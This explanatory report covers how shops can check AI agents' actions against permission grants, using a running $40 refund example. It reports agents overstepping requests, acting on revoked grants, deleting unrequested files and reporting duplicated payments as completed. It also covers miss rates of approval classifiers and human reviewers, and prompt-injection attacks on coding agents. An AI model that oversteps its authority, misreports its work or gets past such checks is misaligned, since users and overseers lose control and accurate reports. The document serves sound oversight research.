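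The 17 advisories can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many approvals these products handled correctly. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro classified the advisories himself and had a language model independently recode 12 of them. Its classifications matched his for 11 of the 12, and its decisions about which advisories to include matched his in 18 of 21 cases.

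### Completed tasks with no valid permission

Agent benchmarks usually score whether the agent finished the task, so an agent can score well while acting without permission. In τ-bench, an agent with access to a shop's database serves a simulated customer, and a program scores the database's final state. Santos-Grueiro added a rule to three of the τ-bench retail tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) that the agent needs a revocable grant for the customer's account. In one condition, the grant was revoked just before the agent's first change.

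Four of the five models tested made the change in all three tasks. The fifth, a small model that rarely finished any task, made it once. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit because it compares only the database, and the grant was stored elsewhere. When the service checked the grant as part of each change, no changes with a revoked grant went through, as the design guarantees.

The test is very small, with three tasks and one run per model in each condition. Santos-Grueiro added the permission rule, so τ-bench wasn't designed to score it. The test shows that the scorer can't detect a revoked permission, but it doesn't show how often agents act on one.

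Other benchmarks have the same gap. In the EffectMatch experiments, the researchers added an unrequested reminder to 12 runs of the benchmark ToolSandbox, and all 12 still passed its checks on whether the agent had reached the goal. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something outside the user's request in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. Configurations that completed more tasks were neither better nor worse at staying within the request. So a shop that checks only whether the customer's complaint is closed learns almost nothing about whether the agent had permission for what it did.

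### Limits on several actions together

Some violations don't appear in any single action. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which hands the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each purchasing agent stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. A checker that compares each purchase only with the buying agent's own permission will pass both.

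To find the excess, the checker has to count purchases against the original grant. For a grant g with a limit L, the test is

total of all effects under g, or under any grant derived from g, ≤ L.

With L = 1 and two purchases, the total is 2 and the test fails. The checker can only compute the total if each delegated grant names the grant it came from. Without that link, it finds two separate permissions to buy one item, each matched by one purchase.

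The same problem can arise with a single agent. Santos-Grueiro's test doesn't use up a grant, so an application that allows only one use has to declare that limit. If the shop doesn't declare it, a second $40 refund on order 1174 passes all five checks, because the grant is still live, the parcel is still missing and the amount still matches.

When grants can run out, the checker can also raise a false alarm by assigning an effect to the wrong grant. Suppose order 1174 has one grant for a refund of up to $40 and another for a refund of up to $20, and the agent refunds $20 and then $40. If the checker assigns the $20 refund to the $40 grant, only the $20 grant remains for the second refund, and the checker raises an alarm even though the opposite assignment would cover both. The shop avoids this problem if its gateway saves the grant identifier with each refund.

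Counting purchases afterwards detects the second one too late to stop it. Zhou and Zhang instead have agents reserve their share of a common limit before buying anything. Each agent checks how much of the limit remains and reserves its part in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last item. In their review of how agents obtain permission, Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined effects as one of two main unsolved problems. *APEX* (2026), a system that checks agents' effects before they commit, comes with a proof that every effect is authorised. The proof assumes that the task's rules already contain any limits on repeated or cumulative actions, which can leave the user to supply them.

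### Requests in ordinary language

So far the grant has named an order and an amount, but many people type a sentence and expect the agent to work out the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, acceptable airports or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. If the agent buys a $900 non-refundable ticket, a checker can't determine from this request whether the purchase was authorised.

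*MobileGrail* (2026), a safety system for agents that operate phones, distinguishes between filling in a detail and adding an operation. In its example, a user asks for a calendar entry. The agent may take the address from a booking confirmation, because an event needs a location. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not follow it, because the user never asked it to send anything. The rule also limits broad requests, so "Do what Ella tells you" doesn't by itself permit a transfer to Ella's account.

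Zhang, Li and colleagues build their benchmark on a similar idea. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond a request. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and one or more specific actions outside that instruction. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes several. The emails are all unimportant, but she only asked for suggestions. Tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the violations, and a check for damage alone would miss them.

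A language model then judged each run from the full log and the final state of the files and services. A person who hadn't seen its answers checked a sample of 100 runs and agreed with it on 97. This is encouraging, but the model had an easier job than a shop's checker would, because it only had to decide whether the agent had taken the listed actions, not whether it had overstepped in other ways. The tasks also came from known failures and put agents under pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use.

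The wording of the request strongly affects such results. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three of four agents deleted an old backup of passwords and keys when a user asked them to clean up a folder that also contained two junk files and two project files. Users rarely list what is off-limits, and a test that lists it mostly measures whether the agent can follow the list. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises a benchmark of 500 tasks of this kind. When the researchers removed the sentence that stated the permitted scope, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

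A checker that treats every action the request doesn't mention as unauthorised would raise many false alarms. An agent that refunds an order has to look up the order first, and customers don't ask for the lookup. Strict checks cause false alarms even when the grant is precise. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to one exact version of a ticket, so an edit to any field made the approval invalid. The service refused 16 changes because somebody had edited an unrelated field. In a separate set of nine harmless cases, the service refused all nine when it tracked changes to the whole system, but allowed them all when it tracked only the facts relevant to the action.

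The checker can avoid some false alarms by comparing results and ignoring how the agent reached them. Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 36 runs in which they had repeated a step. It accepted the 27 runs in which the repetition did not change the final state and rejected the other nine. For a shopping task, they also set the comparison to ignore the order of items in the cart and the system-generated identifiers for new items. The shop would similarly ignore transaction numbers when it compares a refund with a grant, but still check the amount and the card.

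None of this settles what "Handle my travel" permits. A checker can send unclear cases to a person, who decides what the request covered, but it's better if the agent asks before it acts. On the benchmark from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The researchers didn't assign agents to ask, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Users can also write standing rules in plain language, such as "always ask before you delete anything". They still have to decide each case that such a rule covers, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out.

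### Does a later check come too late?

A check at 18:00 can't stop a payment that went out at 14:02. The shop may be able to recover the money, but it can't undo the disclosure if an agent has emailed a customer's file to a stranger. It is therefore reasonable for the shop to put its effort into the gateway and treat later checks as record-keeping.

The gateway matters more for effects that nobody can reverse, but it can only judge what it knows before execution. EffectMatch tested how much this restricts it, using 38 pairs of business tasks. In each pair, one task was clean and the other had a hidden extra effect, but the information available before execution was identical. A strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to approve or withhold each action. It approved 8 pairs and withheld 30, so it blocked 30 hidden effects but also 30 clean tasks. Any approver faces the same trade-off, since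 each approval lets through both tasks in a pair. A comparison after execution distinguished the two tasks in all 38 pairs. The pairs were designed to look identical before execution, so the test doesn't indicate how common hidden effects are.

Some systems can also check an action after running it and still prevent its effect. Many databases can run a change provisionally, in a transaction that the system can cancel. EffectMatch runs the action this way, compares the provisional changes with the approved ones, and makes the changes permanent only if the two match. On 12 business tasks with planted errors, it rejected all 117 wrong results and kept all 36 correct ones. Someone had to write out the approved result for each task beforehand, which would be a lot of work for a shop with hundreds of kinds of action. A payment company's service usually can't hold a refund provisionally for the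 shop to inspect, so a shop that finds a mismatch can only block later actions, such as a message to the customer or another refund from the same agent.

A later check also finds violations that the gateway could not stop. The $90 refund never passed through the gateway and appears only in the ledger. With the two purchasing agents, each purchase looks correct when it is made, and the excess appears only when somebody adds up the purchases.

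Finally, the gateway may enforce the wrong rule. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a system correctly records that an agent may send one summary to Alice, but then issues a credential for sending any mail, so the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify in detail what a system should verify before it releases an action. But they acknowledge that allowing an action doesn't establish that the system understood the user's intent, that its evidence was true or that the outcome was correct.

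The checker has to compare the action with the user's original approval to find such errors. If it reruns the gateway's rules, it will repeat the gateway's mistakes and report that everything matched. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this weakness in his experiments, where the service and the program that graded it could share errors in the policy. A shop can reduce the risk by having someone who didn't write the rules read a sample of the refunds that passed.

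## Settling uncertain outcomes and repairing mismatches

At 14:02 the support agent sends the $40 refund on order 1174. The payment company moves the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, and the program running the agent then crashes. At 14:03 the supervisor who approved the refund moves to another team and loses authority over refunds, which ends the grant. A replacement program starts at 14:05, loads the saved state and finds that the refund was sent but no reply was received. The refund is an *unknown outcome*, meaning the system cannot yet tell whether the action took effect.

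Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, start from almost the same case. If the program sends the refund again, the customer may receive $80. If it treats the silence as a failure, it may free the grant's single refund for another use too early. If it drops everything connected with the order, nobody records a refund that was perfectly proper. Marla and Bhatnagar argue that the program has to keep three questions apart:

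- May it send a new request now?
- Can the old request still take effect?
- Does it have, or can it get, durable evidence that settles what happened?

In the example, the grant ended at 14:03, so the program is no longer allowed to send a new refund. But checking whether the old one went through doesn't require permission to pay. Marla and Bhatnagar give the recovering program a separate, read-only permission that survives the revocation, so it can find the old refund and record it but not send another. A shop that cuts off all of the agent's access at once loses this option.

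Until the program has an answer, it keeps the grant's one refund *reserved*, which means the refund counts as neither spent nor available. The old request may also still be waiting in a queue at 14:03 and go out at 14:10. The resulting payment is an unauthorised effect, since no live grant covers it by then. Marla and Bhatnagar count it separately from a refund that the shop sent after the revocation, because they don't assume that a revocation can recall a request already on its way.

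### Why an empty lookup is not proof

Suppose the replacement program searches the payment company's ledger at 14:05 and finds no refund on order 1174. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in transit, or the payment company may have made the refund but not yet added it to the ledger. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an HTTP error, the standard failure code of a web service, does not by itself establish that nothing happened.

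Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't settle whether a timed-out request will still run. The proof compares two cases that look the same to the program. In both, the request times out at time t₀, but in one it never runs and in the other it runs at t₀ + δ. Lookups may lag behind the true state by up to λ.

1. Suppose the program always gets the customer paid within some time T when the original request never runs. It can only do this by sending the refund again before t₀ + T.
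2. Now suppose the original request is merely slow, with δ > T + λ. Every lookup before t₀ + T is empty, exactly as it would be if the request had vanished.
3. The program has seen the same things, so it sends the refund again. The original then goes through as well, and the customer receives $80.

The argument applies to any program, however sophisticated, that acts only on what it observes. The argument no longer holds if the payment company guarantees that a request either runs within a known time Δ or never runs. The program can then wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, check once and trust the result. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

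### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request so the service can recognise repeats. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if it receives the key again. If the agent attached key R-1174 to the refund at 14:02, the replacement program can send the same request with the same key. The customer gets a single $40 refund whether the original request arrived, got lost or is still in transit. Li proves that repeating a request with the same key until a confirmation arrives produces exactly one effect, provided the service honours the key.

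The service also has to keep the key long enough to cover any retries, and many services keep keys only for a limited time. The caller has to reuse the same key when it retries, so it should create the key before the first attempt and store it where it will survive a crash.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment but doesn't authorize the first one. If the 14:02 request never reached the payment company, a retry with the same key at 14:05 issues the refund for the first time, two minutes after the grant ended.

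### Four recovery policies compared

Marla and Bhatnagar tested four recovery policies on these problems without using a language model. Each run, which they call a history, was a scripted sequence of events around one simulated refund, with permission for exactly one payment. They ran every history on two systems that save a program's progress and resume it after a crash: LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and Temporal, which runs long business processes. On LangGraph, they forced an error, closed the program, and had a second program load the saved state. On Temporal, they killed the worker program before it could report back, and Temporal passed the job to another worker.

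They wrote 14 schedules of events. In some, the permission ended or the refund's details changed before the first permission check. In others, the confirmation got lost, the payment went through only after an empty lookup, the program crashed before or after recording the result, or the payment service had already forgotten the key. Each schedule ran under three provider contracts, meaning three sets of promises from the payment service:

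- it recognises repeated keys for a limited period
- it lets callers look up past payments but doesn't recognise repeats
- it does neither, so its outcomes are opaque.

Combining two systems, 14 schedules, three contracts and four policies gives 336 histories, or 42 for each policy on each system. A checker compared what the program reported with the payment service's ledger, which the recovering program couldn't see. The results were identical on the two systems.

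| Policy | What it does after an interruption | Passed, of 42 | Paid correctly | Correctly denied | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | Sends again with a new key, relying on the old permission check | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Revalidation | Checks the current permission, then sends again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Stable-key retry | Sends again with the original key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
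| Ledger reconciliation | Looks up the first request and never sends again | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Cached retry reported success in 27 histories, but in 12 of them the customer had received too much because the new key made each retry look like a new refund.

Revalidation stopped the retries that came after a revocation and left the outcomes of those six refunds unknown. It did not prevent overpayment in six histories where the permission was live, because a live permission does not show whether the payment has already happened.

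With stable-key retry, nine histories ended in overpayment because the service didn't recognise keys or no longer had this key on record. Six repeat requests also went out without current permission. Some histories had both faults, so 11 failed in total. Marla and Bhatnagar acknowledge that their rule is strict here. Some protocols deliberately let a program resend a request it prepared under a valid grant, and a retry under such a protocol wouldn't be a violation.

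Ledger reconciliation broke no rule in any history. Three of its six unknown outcomes involved an opaque service, after a lost confirmation or an expired key. In the other three, one for each contract, the payment was still pending when the program checked. All six count as passes because the program correctly reported the outcome as unknown, but the shop still has to follow up on those refunds. The test also favors a policy that never resends, because none of the schedules the paper describes includes a request that is permanently lost. If one were lost, this policy would leave the customer unpaid until somebody intervened.

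The results depended on both the payment service and what the program had saved. If the program had stored the confirmation before the crash, even refunds sent to an opaque service could be settled without another request. So a program should save the service's reply before doing anything else with it.

Marla and Bhatnagar's project produced the policies, the simulated payment service and the checker, so a misunderstanding built into all three could go unnoticed. The policies are simplified versions written for the test, not the default behaviour of LangGraph or Temporal. Both systems ran the same policy code, so their agreement is unsurprising. The 42 histories are hand-picked cases, so a perfect score doesn't show how often the policy works in practice.

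A smaller test ran six recovery cases on parts of InfinityOS with simulated storage. InfinityOS is a product of Arya.ai, where both researchers work. The software settled five of the cases and never sent a payment twice. The outcome of the other case, a lost confirmation from an opaque service, remained unknown.

### How often agents duplicate an effect

Li ran nine language models through 25,930 simulated episodes in which they billed customers, sent email, published posts and deployed software while the services malfunctioned in twelve ways. A program graded each episode using a ledger of what had taken effect. The six strongest models nearly always checked the outcome before retrying. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

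Checking for an effect before resending the request didn't help when the original was still in transit, and the strongest models duplicated the effect in 56% of those episodes. Their duplication rate was 74% when the network itself delivered a request twice, because the agent saw only a success message and had no reason to check. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the lookup's published delay to pass, but the original request had not yet arrived.

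A lookup that can miss recent effects was sometimes worse than no lookup. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of writes when they had such a lookup and 13% when they had none. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who knew whether the write had taken effect.

Waiting longer works if the delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds to go through, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% of tasks the right number of effects. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting a full hour raised the share of such tasks only to 84%. Li then changed the services so that every write accepted an idempotency key. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further instructions, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry.

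Software around the model can increase errors. Many programming libraries automatically resend a request that times out, and adding this behaviour cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Li also tested a protective layer that sent the model a message saying the layer would check before any retry. One strong model then sent the operator fewer requests for help, and its rate of duplicates on slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

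In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A supervisor who read only the report would have no reason to look for a second payment. The services were simulated and Li chose how often each fault occurred, so these percentages are not rates for real deployments. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22%.

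### Restoring an old checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, including its conversation and plans, that an operator can restore after an error. The copy covers only the agent. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, restoring it removes the agent's memory of the payment but does not reverse the payment.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent behaves after a restore. In all 10 trials with a restore, the agent created a new reference number for a bank transfer it had already made, so the simulated bank accepted the repeat as a new transfer. This happened in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

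They also found that a restore can bring back authority that the agent has already used. In their example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and issues a single-use token. The agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when the token was still unused, and tells it to delete another customer's data. If the server checks only the token's signature, which is still valid, the second deletion goes through. Both attempts succeeded in the experiment. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

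The shop's record of whether grant 88 has been used therefore belongs with the gateway or the payment company, where restoring the agent can't reset it. The experiments were small and used one model, but the failure has a simple enough cause that more trials would probably give the same result. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a backup of Vault, a widely used system for storing passwords and keys.

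Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, logs every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the saved result instead of running the call again. If the call differs, for example in the recipient, the operator has to start an explicitly separate branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled.

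### Undo, compensation and rollback

Suppose the ledger now lists two $40 refunds on order 1174. The shop now knows the outcome and has to decide what to do about the second refund. A database can undo a change by restoring the old values, because it controls all the data involved. The shop doesn't control the payment company's ledger or the customer's bank account, so it can only *compensate*, which means offsetting the effect with a later action, such as a $40 charge.

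The usual method is the *saga*, which comes from database research. The developer splits a long job into steps and gives each a compensating action. To replace a lost parcel, the shop might reserve a new item, charge for express delivery and book a courier. If the booking fails, the saga works backwards, refunding the delivery charge and then releasing the item. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that compensation is weaker than a database's undo, because other people and systems can see each effect and act on it until the compensation runs. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation.

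*Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, chooses among three responses. If an effect has an exact inverse, the system undoes it. If there is no inverse, but a later action can bring the records back within the rules before a deadline, it compensates with that action. Otherwise it refuses or passes the case to a human. It always records a compensation as a new entry in the history, and a repair may not remove the evidence that triggered it. The shop's records should likewise keep three entries for order 1174, two refunds and a charge, so that an auditor can see that the agent issued the refund twice.

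*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes rollback as one of six ways a control system can interrupt an agent. The system saves a checkpoint before the agent acts and keeps a list of the external effects that follow. To roll back, it runs the compensating action for each listed effect that has one and returns the agent to the checkpoint. A plain restore would leave the external effects in place.

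Tallam's example is a user who asks an agent to "clean up my calendar for next week". The agent cancels meetings that the user meant to keep and moves others so that they clash. The agent's permission to edit the calendar covers each change, but together the changes are not what the user wanted. Tallam would first require approval for any plan that cancels more than a set number of meetings. If the damage is discovered only afterwards, rollback restores the cancelled meetings and moves the others back.

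Restoring a cancelled meeting to the calendar may not undo the effects of the cancellation. A colleague who received the notice may have accepted another meeting at that hour, or another agent may have booked the room. Tallam lists compensation when several agents work at once as an open problem.

Nobody has shown that this rollback works. Tallam built a reference implementation of the decision engine, with the agent and surrounding systems simulated, but reports no test of rollback or of the calendar case. The attacks Tallam replayed were a confidential read followed by an external message, a sub-agent writing outside its permissions, and a forged delegation. The right response to each was to restrict or refuse an action beforehand, so there was nothing to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism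 of any kind in only 27. None measured the rollback of outside effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

### Who may authorise the compensation

Permission to refund a customer $40 doesn't obviously include permission to charge the customer $40, even if the charge corrects a mistake. Designers disagree about where that permission should come from. Tallam holds that a policy which authorises an action under some condition also authorises compensating for it if the condition turns out to be false. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes writing the compensating action into the capability token, the credential that carries the permission. When one agent hands work to another, the second would then receive permission to compensate for an action along with permission to take it. The paper calls this claim "highly contestable" and considers the objection that compensation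 belongs in the workflow plan rather than in a permission.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, instead records whether an effect can be rolled back and keeps the evidence needed to reconcile it. It doesn't compensate for the effect, because any compensation would be a new protected operation that needs its own authorisation.

Building in the permission makes most sense when speed matters and the repair costs nobody anything. If an agent reserves a hotel room and the flight then falls through, it should be able to release the room without waiting for human approval. Separate authorisation is safer for the duplicate refund, because repairing it takes money from a customer. An agent with standing permission to "correct" refunds could charge hundreds of people by mistake, and an attacker who could make a refund look like a duplicate could have the agent charge them on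 purpose. The shop can keep the authorisation narrow by naming the transaction to be offset, capping the charge at that transaction's amount and allowing it only once.

Grants often end just when something has gone wrong, as this one did at 14:03. If the permission to compensate ends with the grant, nobody can use it. That permission has to outlive the grant, as the read-only permission does in *Permission to Retry*, or come from someone who still has authority.

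### When the compensation fails

A compensating charge crosses the same network as the refund, so its confirmation can also get lost. A program that then charges again may take $80 from the customer to correct a $40 mistake. The charge therefore needs its own idempotency key and a check against the ledger. The charge can also fail, for instance because the customer has cancelled the card.

The agent may also compensate the wrong action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system that applies sagas to language-model agents, for relying on model prompts to find the inputs for compensating calls, because a model can make them up. One of Li's test tasks carries a similar risk. The agent must refund a duplicate charge, and refunding the original counts as damage. Software can avoid this by copying the transaction number from the ledger entry that revealed the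 mismatch.

If the compensation fails, most designs hand the case to a person. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that the literature tends to assume the user is available immediately, though they may be asleep or offline. It treats the question of what should happen in the meantime as unsolved. A successful compensation doesn't erase the original error. Li counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

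### Ratification after the fact

The supervisor may decide that the second $40 isn't worth recovering from a customer who has already waited two weeks for a parcel. In Mandato, the system of signed mandates, the principal can *ratify* an action by signing an approval afterwards. The approval changes the action's legal position but not its original log entry. Racioppi took ratification from the civil law of agency, in which one person acts in another's name.

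The second refund remains unauthorised after ratification because no grant covered it when the payment company made it. The shop should keep counting it as an error when judging the agent's reliability. Otherwise a generous supervisor would make a careless agent look dependable. The person who ratifies the refund must also have authority at the time, so the supervisor who changed teams at 14:03 can't do it.

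Racioppi's rule covers actions that the proxy logged and then denied or sent to a human. As written, it would not cover the $90 refund that a script sent straight to the payment company, because the proxy has no entry for it. No one has tested ratification in practice, and Racioppi describes the legal reading of mandates as a claim for scholars and courts to settle.

### Effects that nobody can repair

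Some mismatches, such as a customer's file emailed to a stranger, cannot be repaired. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* opens with a user losing a deposit that no compensating action can return. In such cases, the shop can only record what happened, tell the people affected and stop the agent from doing it again.

These effects can't be repaired later, so the decision to allow them has to be made before the agent acts. Tallam's architecture sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable ones, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It treats a bank transfer as non-compensable, so a person must approve it. Tallam concedes that this leaves the problem to whoever writes the policy. There is no general method yet for delaying irreversible steps until the reversible ones have been checked, though in simple cases the right order is clear. For example,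 the support agent can look for the refund in the ledger before it emails the customer that the money is on its way.

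## Turning past results into error rates and approval thresholds

After a few weeks of reconciliation, the shop knows which refunds exceeded the agent's authority. The share that did estimates how often the agent will overstep again, and the shop can use it to decide which refunds a supervisor should approve beforehand. The estimate should include refunds whose outcome is unknown, because leaving them out can make the agent look better than it is. With 750 clean refunds and three unresolved ones, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.4%.

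### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a proposed action exceeds the agent's authority, L the loss if such an action goes through, and c the cost of having a person review it. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every mismatch. With a review, the shop pays c and loses nothing else. Without one, it loses pL on average. It should therefore allow the action without review when

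pL < c, which is the same as p < c/L.

If a mismatch costs $500 and a review costs $2, the threshold is 2/500, or 0.4%. An agent that oversteps once in 1,000 actions costs the shop an average of 50 cents per action when it works alone, which is less than the cost of a review. At one mismatch in 100 actions, the expected loss rises to $5 per action, so the $2 review is worth paying for. The cost c should include the customer's wait as well as the supervisor's time, which makes review more expensive at night than at noon.

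The shop doesn't know p and has to estimate it. If each action has the same independent chance p of a mismatch, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 checked actions without a mismatch, the upper bound is about 1%, which is above the 0.4% threshold, so the reviews continue. To bring the bound down to the threshold, the shop needs about 750 checked actions with no mismatches, or nearly 1,200 with one. For an action that could cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.004%, and the shop would need 75,000 checked actions with no mismatches. Few shops will ever have that many, so a good record can't justify skipping review for such an action.

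Using the upper bound is more cautious than the cost rule strictly requires. A shop that began by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate an average rate of 1/302, or 0.33%, after 300 clean actions and would stop reviewing. The bound is still the better guide because the two possible mistakes differ in size. Reviewing another 450 actions costs a total of $900, while an agent with a true error rate of 1% loses the shop $5 per action until somebody notices.

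### Correcting for an imperfect checker

These counts also assume that the checker labels every action correctly. A checker that compares refunds with loosely worded grants will miss some mismatches and flag some proper refunds. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of real mismatches that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of proper actions that it flags. If the true mismatch rate is p, the checker flags a share

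q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the checker flags 1.3% of refunds, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The true mismatch rate is (0.013 − 0.005)/(0.80 − 0.005), or about 1.0%. Out of 10,000 refunds, the checker flags 130, of which about 80 are real mismatches and 50 are proper refunds. It misses about 20 mismatches. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

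The estimated mismatch rate is very sensitive to f, the false-positive rate. If f were really 1.0%, the same 130 flags would imply a mismatch rate of 0.38%, low enough to stop reviewing. The shop therefore has to measure f carefully, by having a person examine a random sample of refunds, including ones the checker passed. A clean record is also weaker evidence when the checker misses some mismatches. If it catches 80% of them and raises no false alarms, the shop needs about 940 unflagged refunds instead of 750.

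### What human reviewers and classifiers miss

Human reviewers can miss far more than the cost rule assumed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic sells the automatic approver that did better in the same test. But customers approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use, so inattention probably occurs outside the test too, even if most of the commands they approve are harmless.

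If a review catches only a share d of mismatches, it saves dpL instead of pL, and it pays for itself only when p > c/(dL). With d at 13.6%, the threshold in the example rises from 0.4% to 2.9%. At a 2% mismatch rate, a review this poor isn't worth $2, but that doesn't make the agent safe to leave alone. The shop needs a better check or a narrower permission.

One alternative is an approval classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it. Most other calls go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass, which reasons in writing, rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second pass, false blocks fall to 0.4%, but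 misses rise to 17%.

Error rates vary widely with the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases and measured a miss rate of 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority, according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

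| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Actions | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% | not measured |
| Real cases of overstepping | 52 | not measured | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | not measured | 5.7% |
| Planted commands, same as the human testers | 1,053 | not measured | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after changes | not stated | not measured | 7% |
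| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253 | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to do what the user asked. It is based on only 52 cases, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. The ambiguous tasks test this same weakness. Part of their 81% miss rate comes from actions that never reach the classifier, but the rate was still 70.3% on the 160 actions of the kind it reviews.

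Most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose ten of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The classifier blocks about eight of those and about 40 harmless calls, so five in six blocks are mistakes. A shop that counted every block as a mismatch would put the agent's error rate at 0.48% when it is 0.1%.

Figures for competing products are scarcer. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to test several coding agents with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with its Auto-review mode on, compared with 19.03% with full access, and in none of the attempts against the Claude models in auto mode. These rates measure attacks on a whole system, so they aren't comparable with a classifier's miss rate. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only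 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier can explain little of their resistance. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change Codex's result.

### Why a good record can mislead

A denied action has no outcome, so an error rate based only on executed actions can be too low. Suppose a shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 20 of which exceed its authority, and a supervisor stops 15 of those 20. The ledger then contains five unauthorised refunds out of 985, a rate of 0.5%. If the shop drops the reviews because of this figure, the rate rises to 2%. The shop should instead calculate the rate from all the agent's proposals, including the denied ones. Software can check a denied refund against the agent's grant of authority, but nobody can observe what loss it would have caused or whether a suspicious refund was owed. For cheap, reversible actions, the shop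 can let a small random sample through without review and reconcile them afterwards, but it shouldn't do this with actions it can't reverse.

The classifier figures have a similar problem because Anthropic drew its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore omits overreaches that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch. In a separate analysis of real sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the analysis covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, and users who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

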